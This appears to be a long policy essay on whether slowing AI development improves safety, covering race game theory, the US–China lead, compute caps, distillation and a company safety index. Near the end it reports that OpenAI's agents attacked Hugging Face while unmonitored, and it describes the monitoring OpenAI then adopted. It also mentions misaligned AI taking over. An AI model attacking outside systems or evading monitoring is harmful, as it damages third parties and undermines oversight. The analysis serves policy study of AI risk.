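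This argument for cooperation depends on leaders who understand the risk. A government that dismisses the risk has no reason to lower the payoff it assigns to a race from 2 to 1, and little reason to raise the payoff for holding back together. If it also expects the winner to dominate the world, it still faces the original prisoner's dilemma.

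## The case that the effect depends on what causes the delay

A government that dismisses the danger of AI has little reason to slow down, so the value of extra years depends on which developers the delay affects. Careful developers keep their relative position if the delay slows everyone equally, but they fall behind if it slows only those who worry about the danger.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has objected to campaigns for slowing AI because he expects them to fall hardest on safety-conscious actors. This could happen by accident. If campaigns won public support for limiting the compute of "AGI companies", the limits might bind companies that talk openly about AGI and employ safety teams, but miss companies that scoff at the idea and say they are only building powerful tools. Shah also worries that overhangs in compute and algorithms would make it easier for a later misaligned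 AI to take over. Finally, he would rather spend his limited resources on good alignment techniques than on trying to prevent AGI.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace reports a similar worry but still thinks the first guess about whether to slow some AI research should be a strong "probably". In her experience, people in AI safety dismissed the idea as unrealistic while taking on technical projects at least as ambitious. She doubts that economic pressure makes technologies unstoppable. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

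Grace also thinks coordination can happen without a treaty. People don't need an agreement to avoid eating sand, because they don't want to eat it. Developers who came to see dangerous AI as bad for themselves might hold back in the same way, and governments with similar fears might pass similar laws without negotiating. But only those who share the fear would delay for this reason. Grace concedes that someone would still have to deal with irrational people and people with unusual values.

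Grace uses a simple game to show when having a rival is a reason to race. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. But if anyone builds, she assumes a 50% chance that both players lose everything they have. If both hold back, each gets 0. If both build, each loses 6 on average. If only one builds, the builder loses 1 on average and the other loses 10. So each player does best by building if the other builds and holding back if the other holds back.

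With Grace's other numbers unchanged, a player who puts the chance of disaster below 45% should always build, and one who puts it above 90% never should. In between, the best choice is to do whatever the other player does. Grace made up the numbers, so these thresholds aren't evidence about the real odds. Players can also disagree about the danger. Suppose one puts it at 10% and will build regardless, while a rival puts it at 60% and would hold back if the first player did too. Since the first player will build, the rival expects to lose 10 by holding back and 7 by building, and so builds despite being concerned. The rival would hold back if a rule bound them both.

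### Who loses ground

Suppose a careful American company leads a less careful American rival by three months and a Chinese company by six. Suppose also that a delay sets back every company it binds by the same number of months and doesn't affect the others. The table shows which company would lead after the delay, and by how much over its nearest rival.

| Cause of the delay | After four months | After eight months |
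|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Careful company, by three months | Careful company, by three months |
| The careful company holds back alone | American rival, by one month | American rival, by three months |
| The United States holds back | Careful company, by two months | Chinese company, by two months |
| All three hold back | Careful company, by three months | Careful company, by three months |

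Slow progress and a joint slowdown would both delay transformative AI, but slow progress requires no trust or inspectors. It also hurts some developers more than others, depending on what is scarce. If chips are the bottleneck, it favours the United States, which has 74% of the world's computing power, according to a White House figure that *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites from Fortune. If efficient methods matter more, the advantage might shift to Chinese companies, which have become good at getting results from limited hardware.

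A company that holds back alone falls behind everyone else, at home and abroad, unless its example changes what they do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei believes it does. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi considers this a bad trade-off if even the best company's precautions are inadequate, because Anthropic's example also draws others into the race to superintelligence.

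One recent test of the idea came when Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI then made a similar commitment. But according to thezvi, the labs have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI's response is stronger evidence that a rival will copy a promise of openness than that it would copy a costly delay.

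When one country holds back, its law binds careful and careless companies alike, which answers Shah's objection within that country. The law would have to define its targets by what they do, because a company can easily stop using the word "AGI". The law wouldn't bind foreign developers, but they may slow down anyway if they depend on American progress. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. If the Chinese company in the table lost half as much time as the Americans gave up, the careful company would still be two months ahead of it after an eight-month American delay.

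Under a joint slowdown, parties that keep to the agreement would lose ground only to countries outside it and to members that cheat. Most people who discuss a complete pause want a joint one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, which cites the campaign group Pause AI. The group asks for a treaty that China would also sign, with enforcement strong enough to assure each side that the others will stop.

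Cheating on a joint slowdown could be hard to detect. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, compares limits on AI with earlier arms control. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance, and the SALT agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. If one party secretly carries on, the slowdown becomes one-sided, and the honest party may not find out until it has lost the lead.

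### Positions in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

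Amodei wants companies in democracies to slow down together, with government help where competition law stands in the way. He would have them slow down by no more than their lead over China, so he also wants measures to make that lead as large as possible. Kumari reports that these include keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stopping chip smuggling and remote access to data centres, and preventing the theft of models. Amodei thinks these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

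He also hopes to coordinate with China. He thinks the easiest agreements would ban certain dangerous uses of AI. Harder ones would have countries test models for acute risks, set up a global standards body or limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. A broad agreement to slow AI substantially would be hardest, because the reward for breaking it could be enormous. He wants any agreement either to include strong verification or to be modest enough that a country could not gain a decisive military advantage by cheating.

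In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed. One limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors.

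Only the first of Amodei's reasons depends on who takes part in a pause. thezvi therefore joins Scott Alexander in asking Amodei whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, he and those who want a pause disagree mostly about whether such an agreement is possible. If he would not, a treaty with China would not resolve the disagreement. thezvi presumes that Amodei would not favour such a pause.

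Slowing down is also in tension with keeping the largest possible lead. Qian notes that one obvious way to widen the lead is to speed up American AI, including through recursive self-improvement, which pacing is meant to restrain. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Export controls avoid this problem because they slow China without speeding up American labs, but they may make Beijing less willing to cooperate.

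Eli Lifland, who first posed the question about later arrival in a 2022 answer, now works at the AI Futures Project. The day after Amodei's second essay appeared, Lifland called it a step in the right direction in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), but disagreed about how much time developers need. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

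Lifland names two possible deals. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is an ambitious international effort to control the pace of AI as part of a wider set of policies. Plan S is an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, he turns to Plan B, in which the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

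The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, wants the government to prepare before it decides whether to slow AI. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan take seriously the possibility that companies will soon automate AI research and that this would be dangerous, though they are uncertain about both. They also think a slowdown would have serious downsides, because AI could bring new medicines and plentiful robotic labour. They therefore look for steps that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be overblown. A rule that handicapped the most cautious labs would do badly by that standard, because those labs would have lost ground for nothing. Fist and Khan also hope that good preparation could let AI progress faster and spread more widely, which makes preparing attractive even to people who oppose a slowdown.

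Donald Trump rejects slowing down. Kumari quotes his remark, reported by Reuters, that "whoever wins AI wins", and The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax". 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, as saying that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts". That is an argument against slowing down alone, and it largely doesn't apply to a joint slowdown.

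But Trump has accepted some precautions. Amodei praises the White House for agreeing to set up a hotline with China to report AI incidents, and says its accord with leading companies called for steps similar to embedded evaluators. Trump also has not done everything he could to widen the lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that he has been open to selling China some advanced Nvidia chips and has held back from harsher measures against smuggling and distillation. China could respond to such measures by restricting rare earths, and American data centres rely on many Chinese components.

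In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto attributes to Xi Jinping the charge that Amodei's appeal comes from a "Cold War playbook". He also quotes the state-run Global Times, which saw the appeal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global governance. The table suggests why a follower might object even to an honest offer: a slowdown that delays everyone equally leaves the United States in front, and Amodei would combine it with controls meant to push China further back. Chinese leaders would gain from such a deal only if they feared an accident enough to accept second place, or if they got something else in return.

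### How a cap on research compute would work

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in August, offered four tentative options for rules that would bind every American developer. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers. Another would reserve, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish the code and results of that safety research, with limited exceptions. A third option would let companies use AI to speed up their research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier.

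The last option would cap risk, perhaps at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, and let outside assessors judge whether a company exceeded the cap. This could reverse the effect that worries Shah, because a company with strong safety measures would have more freedom to advance. But the assessments would be subjective, and a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them. By December, Lifland preferred limits on compute for now.

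The AI Futures Project published a more detailed version in November. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies first report how they use their compute, then move much of it away from making AI more capable.

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records how many chip-hours the job used and, depending on the kind of work, details such as who ran it, on which model and data, and whether its output will train another model.
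2. The company converts the hours into a common unit, because an hour on a new chip is worth more than an hour on an old one. AI classifiers and human staff then separate capabilities research from other work, and the company estimates how much of its hardware sits idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, and an independent auditor verifies them.

Capabilities research includes training stronger models, running experiments on algorithms, preparing data, and a company's internal use of AI to help with any of these. It also includes work that improves both safety and capabilities, and conversations with customers that the company later uses for training, since the company could otherwise pass off some of its research as customer service. Larsen and Dean admit that many cases will be hard to classify, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can make large advances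 in capability with exempt compute.

In their example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities research, 19% to customers and 4% to other research, then shifts those shares to 19%, 51% and 11%. The company keeps using its chips and can earn money from them, so this restraint costs less than leaving them idle. The cap they analyse is slightly stricter, limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute. They estimate that starting it in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

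Such a deep cut would gain only a year because the cap applies to a share of the company's compute, and the total keeps growing. Suppose a company's compute quadruples every year. Cutting the research share from 60% to 15% reduces research compute to a quarter of its original amount, and one year of growth restores it. Real growth rates may differ, but under any steady growth the cap only postpones large experiments.

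The company would also keep all of its hardware, so if the cap lapsed, it could quadruple its research compute almost at once. This is a milder form of the overhang that Shah feared, and it makes what happens during the year matter more than the delay itself. Larsen and Dean think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to put Plan A or Plan S in place. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

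The disclosures could be useful without the cap. Almost any limit on AI development fails if a company can ignore it on part of its hardware and hide the records, so competitors have reason to doubt one another's promises. Audited figures would let a cautious company prove its restraint, and rivals could make their own restraint conditional on that proof. Larsen and Dean hope this would encourage other companies to follow. But while disclosure is voluntary, the least careful company can refuse, and the scheme then has the weakness that Shah identified. A law would remove that weakness within one country, but a foreign rival would have to accept the audits too.

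The measures Amodei favours would gain less time, according to estimates from the AI Futures Project's model that Lifland reports. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Those estimates generously assume that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Keeping to it throughout takeoff would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

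These are median results from one group's model, with wide uncertainty. If they are roughly right, Anthropic has given up little time and so has taken little risk of letting a careless rival take the lead.

### Lifland's doubt of 2022 and his position now

In 2022, Lifland leaned slightly towards thinking that more time would help, despite his fear that careless actors would be in the lead. He did not distinguish a technical delay from one caused by a treaty or a unilateral halt.

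By 2026 he was recommending a delay that would begin while American companies still led. In *AI 2040*, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues have since suggested that it may be better to start with domestic rules and then extend them abroad, as early as possible. They argue that a domestic slowdown would leave Chinese companies less to distil or steal, so China would not gain the full length of the delay. They think the United States government could require such a slowdown with almost no further preparation, though preparing would make it cheaper and more effective.

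The new position partly answers the old doubt. An early agreement would bind today's leaders before less careful ones could replace them, and China would slow down somewhat even without signing. But Lifland still believes that safety requires far more time than the United States can gain alone, so his plan depends on the Chinese government being willing to make a deal. Plan B shows that he has not ruled out the hostile conditions he feared in 2022. If talks failed, the United States would have to resume the race with whatever lead it still had after the pause.

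## Whether a delay would change who leads

If a careful American company slows down, another American company may overtake it within weeks. China would need longer, and a short American slowdown might not put China in the lead. A delay of a decade or more is riskier for the American lead because China may be able to make its own advanced chips by then.

### Turnover among companies

The research group Epoch AI compiles an index of how capable language models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leader changed 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4, and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

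A new leading model sometimes comes from the company that already led. In Epoch AI's scores from late 2025, GPT-5 has 150.0 points and GPT-5 Pro, which OpenAI released two months later, has 150.3. That difference is much smaller than the margin of error, which puts GPT-5 Pro's true score between about 147 and 153. But the lead also passes between companies. By the same scores, xAI's Grok 4 was narrowly ahead in July 2025, GPT-5 passed it in August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's models in November. xAI was about two years old when Grok 4 led, so a newcomer with enough money for chips can take the lead quickly.

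Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks, which is almost as long as a leading model usually stays in first place. A company that holds back alone for a few months would probably lose the lead, though it might well have lost it without the delay.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. A commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post about short timelines had thought American companies were several years ahead of Chinese ones.

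Other estimates are similar. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind the American frontier in 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap might grow again, from between three and six months to as much as nine, because Chinese labs were losing access to rented chips and to American models they could distil. These estimates use different tests, so they are poor evidence of a trend.

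Most estimates of the American lead also depend on when companies release their models. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, there are also two ways to define the gap. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Published figures are nearly always backward-looking because the forward-looking gap requires a forecast, but anyone planning a slowdown needs that forecast. A Chinese lab that did research at half the American speed and could copy nothing would take 14 months to cover seven months of American progress. If it could copy freely,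 it might take much less than seven months.

### What the compute advantage is worth

In December 2026, ChinaTalk asked how far behind Chinese developers would be if they could learn nothing from American ones. It starts from an estimate, credited to the Institute for Progress (IFP), that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how AI capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch AI observes.

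IFP's own report on pacing gives somewhat different figures, with a compute advantage of about 10 to 1 and a lead of about eight months. It also cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation might lengthen the lead by seven months. That would put Chinese developers about 15 months behind, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 13 or 14.

Published compute ratios vary much more than this. IFP gives one ratio for chip production and another for the compute each country can use. Astral Codex Ten cites an earlier IFP projection of how much compute each country would add in 2026, and Just Security cites national shares from an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis. Forethought's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) compares the two countries and two individual labs.

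| United States to China | What the ratio compares |
|---|---|
| 50–100 to 1 | Production of AI computing power |
| 31 to 1 | Compute added in 2026, if nobody smuggled chips |
| 16 to 1 | Compute available to the leading labs |
| 9 or 10 to 1 | AI compute available to each country |
| About 5 to 1 | High-end AI compute in 2025 (74% and 14% of the world's total) |
| 3.5 to 1 | Compute of one leading American lab and one Chinese counterpart |

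The American advantage over China is 50 or 100 to 1 in chip production but only about 10 to 1 in chip use, because China uses far more chips than it makes. It buys some, smuggles others, uses front companies to order more from foreign factories, and rents the rest through cloud services. The ratio is higher for newly added compute than for total compute because the American advantage has been growing. The United States also divides its compute among more large developers, so its leading lab has a smaller advantage over a Chinese rival than the country has over China.

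The estimate depends heavily on which ratio is used. If each doubling of the compute advantage adds the same number of months to the lead, ChinaTalk's figure of 13 months for a 16-to-1 advantage (four doublings) implies about 3.3 months per doubling. An advantage of 3.5 to 1 would then give a lead of about six months, which is nearly what Epoch AI observes. In that case, compute alone would explain almost the whole gap, and distillation would have narrowed it very little.

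There is a case for each ratio. A lab trains a model on its own chips, which favours comparing single labs. But labs in the same country pick up one another's discoveries, and a country with more compute makes more discoveries, which favours comparing countries. IFP also has some separate evidence for its distillation estimate, from experiments with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, though ChinaTalk calls such evidence scarce. It is also uncertain how many months of lead a compute advantage gives. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, while ChinaTalk's figures imply about 11 months.

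### How a follower keeps up

Distillation saves a follower an expensive kind of training. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American labs now use more than half their compute for methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024. These methods take a lot of trial and error, most of which a follower can skip by training its model on a leading model's answers.

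In one experiment, DeepSeek used distillation, training a small model on 800,000 examples written by its own strongest model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Matching a frontier model takes far more data, which Chinese companies appear to be collecting. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five of them had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

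Followers save in other ways too. ChinaTalk notes that by waiting a few months, a lab can buy the same training data and practice tasks much more cheaply. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how new methods spread through gossip, researchers who change jobs, and attempts to work out a rival's method from public information. Simply knowing that something is possible may lead others to work on it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

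*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) raises a serious objection to making distillation the main explanation. Beren writes from experience at Zyphra, an AI company that distils other models. He says labs mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, which then produces the large gains. He suspects that Chinese labs distil because it is cheaper than hiring experts to write examples, and notes that China has plenty of experts they could hire. If he is right, losing access to American models would raise Chinese labs' costs but not hold them back for half a year.

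Events in 2026 provide an early test. Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says testers who try to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. If distillation shortens Chinese developers' lag by 6.5 months and these safeguards last, Chinese models should eventually fall about 13 months behind. The nine-month lag reported in Tom's Hardware would be a much smaller increase, and tighter rules on renting chips would account for part of it.

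But this may be too soon to judge, and the safeguards have gaps. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When an American model writes software, customers can see the code and the steps it takes, even if its reasoning stays hidden. Chinese labs can train on those steps and check the results with ordinary software tests. Coding is also the skill AI most needs to help with AI research.

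Copying helps a lab stay close to the leader more than it helps the lab get ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. By one Chinese account, he argued that distillation only reproduces what Claude can already do, so ByteDance could keep closing the gap but would struggle to pass the leader. By another account, he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Chinese labs also do original work, especially on making models more efficient, so they would not stop if there were nothing left to copy, but they would probably progress more slowly.

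One exception that could be important is copying a model good enough to do AI research, because the follower can then use it for research as well as offer it as a product. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that distillation is transferring American advances to Chinese systems just as AI begins to speed up its own development. It notes that MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accuses of distillation, already claims that its M2.7 model helped train itself.

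### Slowing down for a year or two

ChinaTalk works out what would happen if the United States alone either delayed releasing finished models or limited the compute and automated research used to develop new ones.

Later releases would slow Chinese labs too, because they would have to wait longer for new models to copy. Suppose a Chinese lab is seven months behind the newest public American models and would be 13 months behind without copying. If American labs keep every new model private for six extra months, and nothing leaks, the gap between public models stays at about seven months, but the private American models are 13 months ahead of the Chinese lab's. Waiting still longer would not widen that lead, because the Chinese lab would already be doing as well as it can by itself. The longer lead would not give safety researchers more time before the next dangerous capability, since work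 inside the American labs would continue as before.

Limits on research compute slow American progress and shrink the American lead. If each halving of compute sets labs back 3.3 months, cutting research compute to a quarter would eventually reduce a 13-month lead to about 6.5 months. If copying then let followers close half of the remaining gap, as ChinaTalk's figures suggest it does today, the lead would be about three months. If copying always closed a fixed 6.5 months, no lead would remain, though a follower has less to copy from a leader that is barely ahead. ChinaTalk judges that such restrictions would use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

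Parrack reaches a similar conclusion. He estimates that the United States has about 9 times as much compute as China, but that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If both labs have equally capable AI, that gives the American lab perhaps 1.9 times the research speed, because researchers cannot divide their work perfectly among more machines.

Those last two numbers imply that speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. If so, an American lab could cut its research compute by about 70% and still advance as fast as an unrestricted Chinese rival. If it cut its research compute to a quarter, roughly what Larsen and Dean's cap would require, it would advance at about 94% of the rival's speed and lose around three weeks of its lead each year, or more if the rival copied its work.

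Parrack's estimate of 1.9 is tentative, and the record since 2023 does not obviously support it. If an American lab did research almost twice as fast, its lead should have kept growing, but the gap has stayed around seven months on average. Copying may have offset the faster research, or extra compute may not yet speed up research that much. Parrack expects the effect of compute to grow as AI takes over more of the research, because a lab with more chips will be able to run more AI researchers.

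He also doubts that racing is as fast as it looks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks or months in 2026. If a steadier pace avoids such setbacks, it might not be much slower overall.

Parrack argues that even if China caught up, the United States could still run about nine times as much AI in its economy and armed forces. Suppose China has one unit of compute and uses half of it for research. If the United States used the same amount for research, it would have 8.5 of its nine units left, 17 times what China has left. The ratio would be lower if several American labs each matched the Chinese effort. This argument is about national power, and it is less reassuring about misalignment, because a country with a ninth of the AI workers could still be the first to build a system that nobody can control.

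### How a short slowdown could go wrong

Parrack considers whether China might pool the compute of all its companies while American companies stay divided. If America has nine times as much compute as China, a single American lab with a ninth of American compute would match China's total, and one with a fifth would have 1.8 times as much. Hindustan Times reports that each of America's technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined, although the giants do not reserve all those chips for research. Pooling would therefore greatly shrink the American advantage but might not reverse it.

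Weak export controls could do more damage to the American lead. Astral Codex Ten reports IFP's projections that, in 2026, smuggling at its usual rate would cut the American advantage in new compute from 31:1 to 10:1. Allowing sales of advanced chips to China would cut it to about 2:1, and aggressive sales could put China ahead. If the ratio of existing compute stocks ever reached 2:1, ChinaTalk's conversion of compute ratios into time would give a lead of only about three months, before accounting for any copying.

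The United States has since approved some of these sales, including sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. IFP also cites a White House claim that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, then the best Chinese model, on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. IFP thinks stricter controls could raise the compute advantage to well over 100 to 1 and, combined with measures against distillation, could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. Chip controls would also make distillation less useful, because a small model learns less from a much larger one. Anthropic also urges tighter controls, though it would profit from weaker Chinese competitors.

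Theft of a model's weights could end a lead of any length. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. According to IFP, AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced state hackers from stealing them. A thief would still need chips to run the model at scale, but if the model could automate AI research, the thief could use it to train a successor.

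One of Parrack's reasons for slowing down is that labs could use the time to improve their security. The extra time only helps if they do, because a lab that keeps a powerful model behind weak security for another six months gives thieves that much longer to steal it.

The United States could also misjudge its lead. If officials planned a seven-month halt based on Epoch AI's average gap, but the true gap was then four months, they might discover the mistake only when a Chinese lab released a better model. A limit on compute is safer in this respect than a full halt, because American labs would keep making progress and could speed up again if the gap shrank. Plan B, by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, makes a similar allowance.

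### Delays of a decade or more

Over ten or twenty years, the lead depends more on who can make chips than on who can copy models. Making the most advanced chips requires machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML has built such machines. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* described the Chinese chipmaker SMIC as still far behind, with more defective chips and worse performance, and expected catching up to take many years. It forecast that AI's most important period would come in 2027 and 2028, while SMIC was still behind.

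A long delay would remove the protection that the American compute advantage provides. Astral Codex Ten says that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production and will probably solve its shortage in the 2030s. A ten-year halt starting in 2027 might therefore end at about the same time as that advantage.

China is also better placed to power large numbers of data centres. According to IFP, it drew level with the United States in electricity generation in 2010, now generates more than twice as much, and added more than 430 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity in 2025. A new American transmission line takes about ten years to plan, permit and build. American voters may slow construction further, since a large majority told Gallup they would oppose an AI data centre in their area. Spare electricity is of limited use to China while it lacks chips, but it would become a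 large advantage if that shortage ended.

In Forethought's scenarios, one of today's leading American companies will very likely develop transformative AI if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027. If that takes until 2035, the United States will probably still lead, but China has a substantial chance of leading, especially if it can make advanced chips without foreign suppliers. Other companies or a government project may also have overtaken today's leading American companies by then. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

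Two of the researchers gave rough estimates, one of the chance that the United States would win the race to AGI, and the other of the chance that each country would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.

| | Automation by 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States wins the race to AGI | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| United States gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
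| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |

Both researchers thought that China's chances would improve substantially between 2027 and 2045. They made these guesses for a calculation about the value of the future, and they say they might have reached a different overall result on another day. The guesses are more useful as a record of what informed people expected than as a measurement.

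That expectation is based partly on Forethought's view that a late takeoff would depend more on building chip factories, which could favor China because it may be able to expand its industry faster than the United States. Like the prediction of a slower takeoff, this argument applies better to slow technical progress than to a deliberate delay.

The rest of the argument also applies to a deliberate delay, because chipmakers would keep working while AI labs waited. An agreement that limited only the training of AI models would give China years to build up its chip industry. China would take the lead if it caught up in chips before the agreement ended and then had the researchers and money to use them. Money is currently a weakness. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese companies could close much of that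 gap in ten years, but are unlikely to do so in one or two.

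## Whether the likely successors care less about alignment

A delay of a few months could put another American company in the lead, and a delay of a decade could put a Chinese company there. Either change would matter for safety only if the new leader cared less about alignment than the old one.

### How to measure concern

The best evidence that a company cares about alignment is what it has already given up for it, but companies seldom publish that. OpenAI did so after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company now requires constant monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Software inspects a model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text) the model reads or writes, and should raise an alarm within 30 minutes of anything worrying.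 The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed.

With a fixed amount of compute, OpenAI could therefore do about 17% less of this training. If its compute quadrupled every year, it would make up the loss in about seven weeks, roughly as long as a leading model stays in first place. That is a significant sacrifice in a close race. But OpenAI made it only after an accident, and it had left the model that attacked Hugging Face unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do.

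One company's figure is not enough for a comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison, but it uses weaker evidence, such as written policies, tests before release and published research. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score, on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

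The table shows the overall results and the three areas that bear most directly on alignment.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
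| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | United States | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The American companies' scores average about 1.8 and the Chinese companies' about 0.7, so on this evidence a Chinese leader would probably be less careful. But the spread among American companies is twice as large as the difference between those averages. If xAI replaced Anthropic in the lead, the leader's score would fall further than if Z.ai did.

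The overall score also covers things like user privacy and the treatment of whistleblowers, which have little to do with alignment. The "existential safety" category comes closest to measuring concern about alignment. It covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its monitoring of the AI it uses internally, its own safety research and its support for outside researchers. Six of the nine companies failed this category. The other three did better because of their research and their support for outside researchers, but the reviewers thought that even they had no explicit strategy. A less careful successor would therefore give up useful research, but not a plan that the reviewers expected to work.

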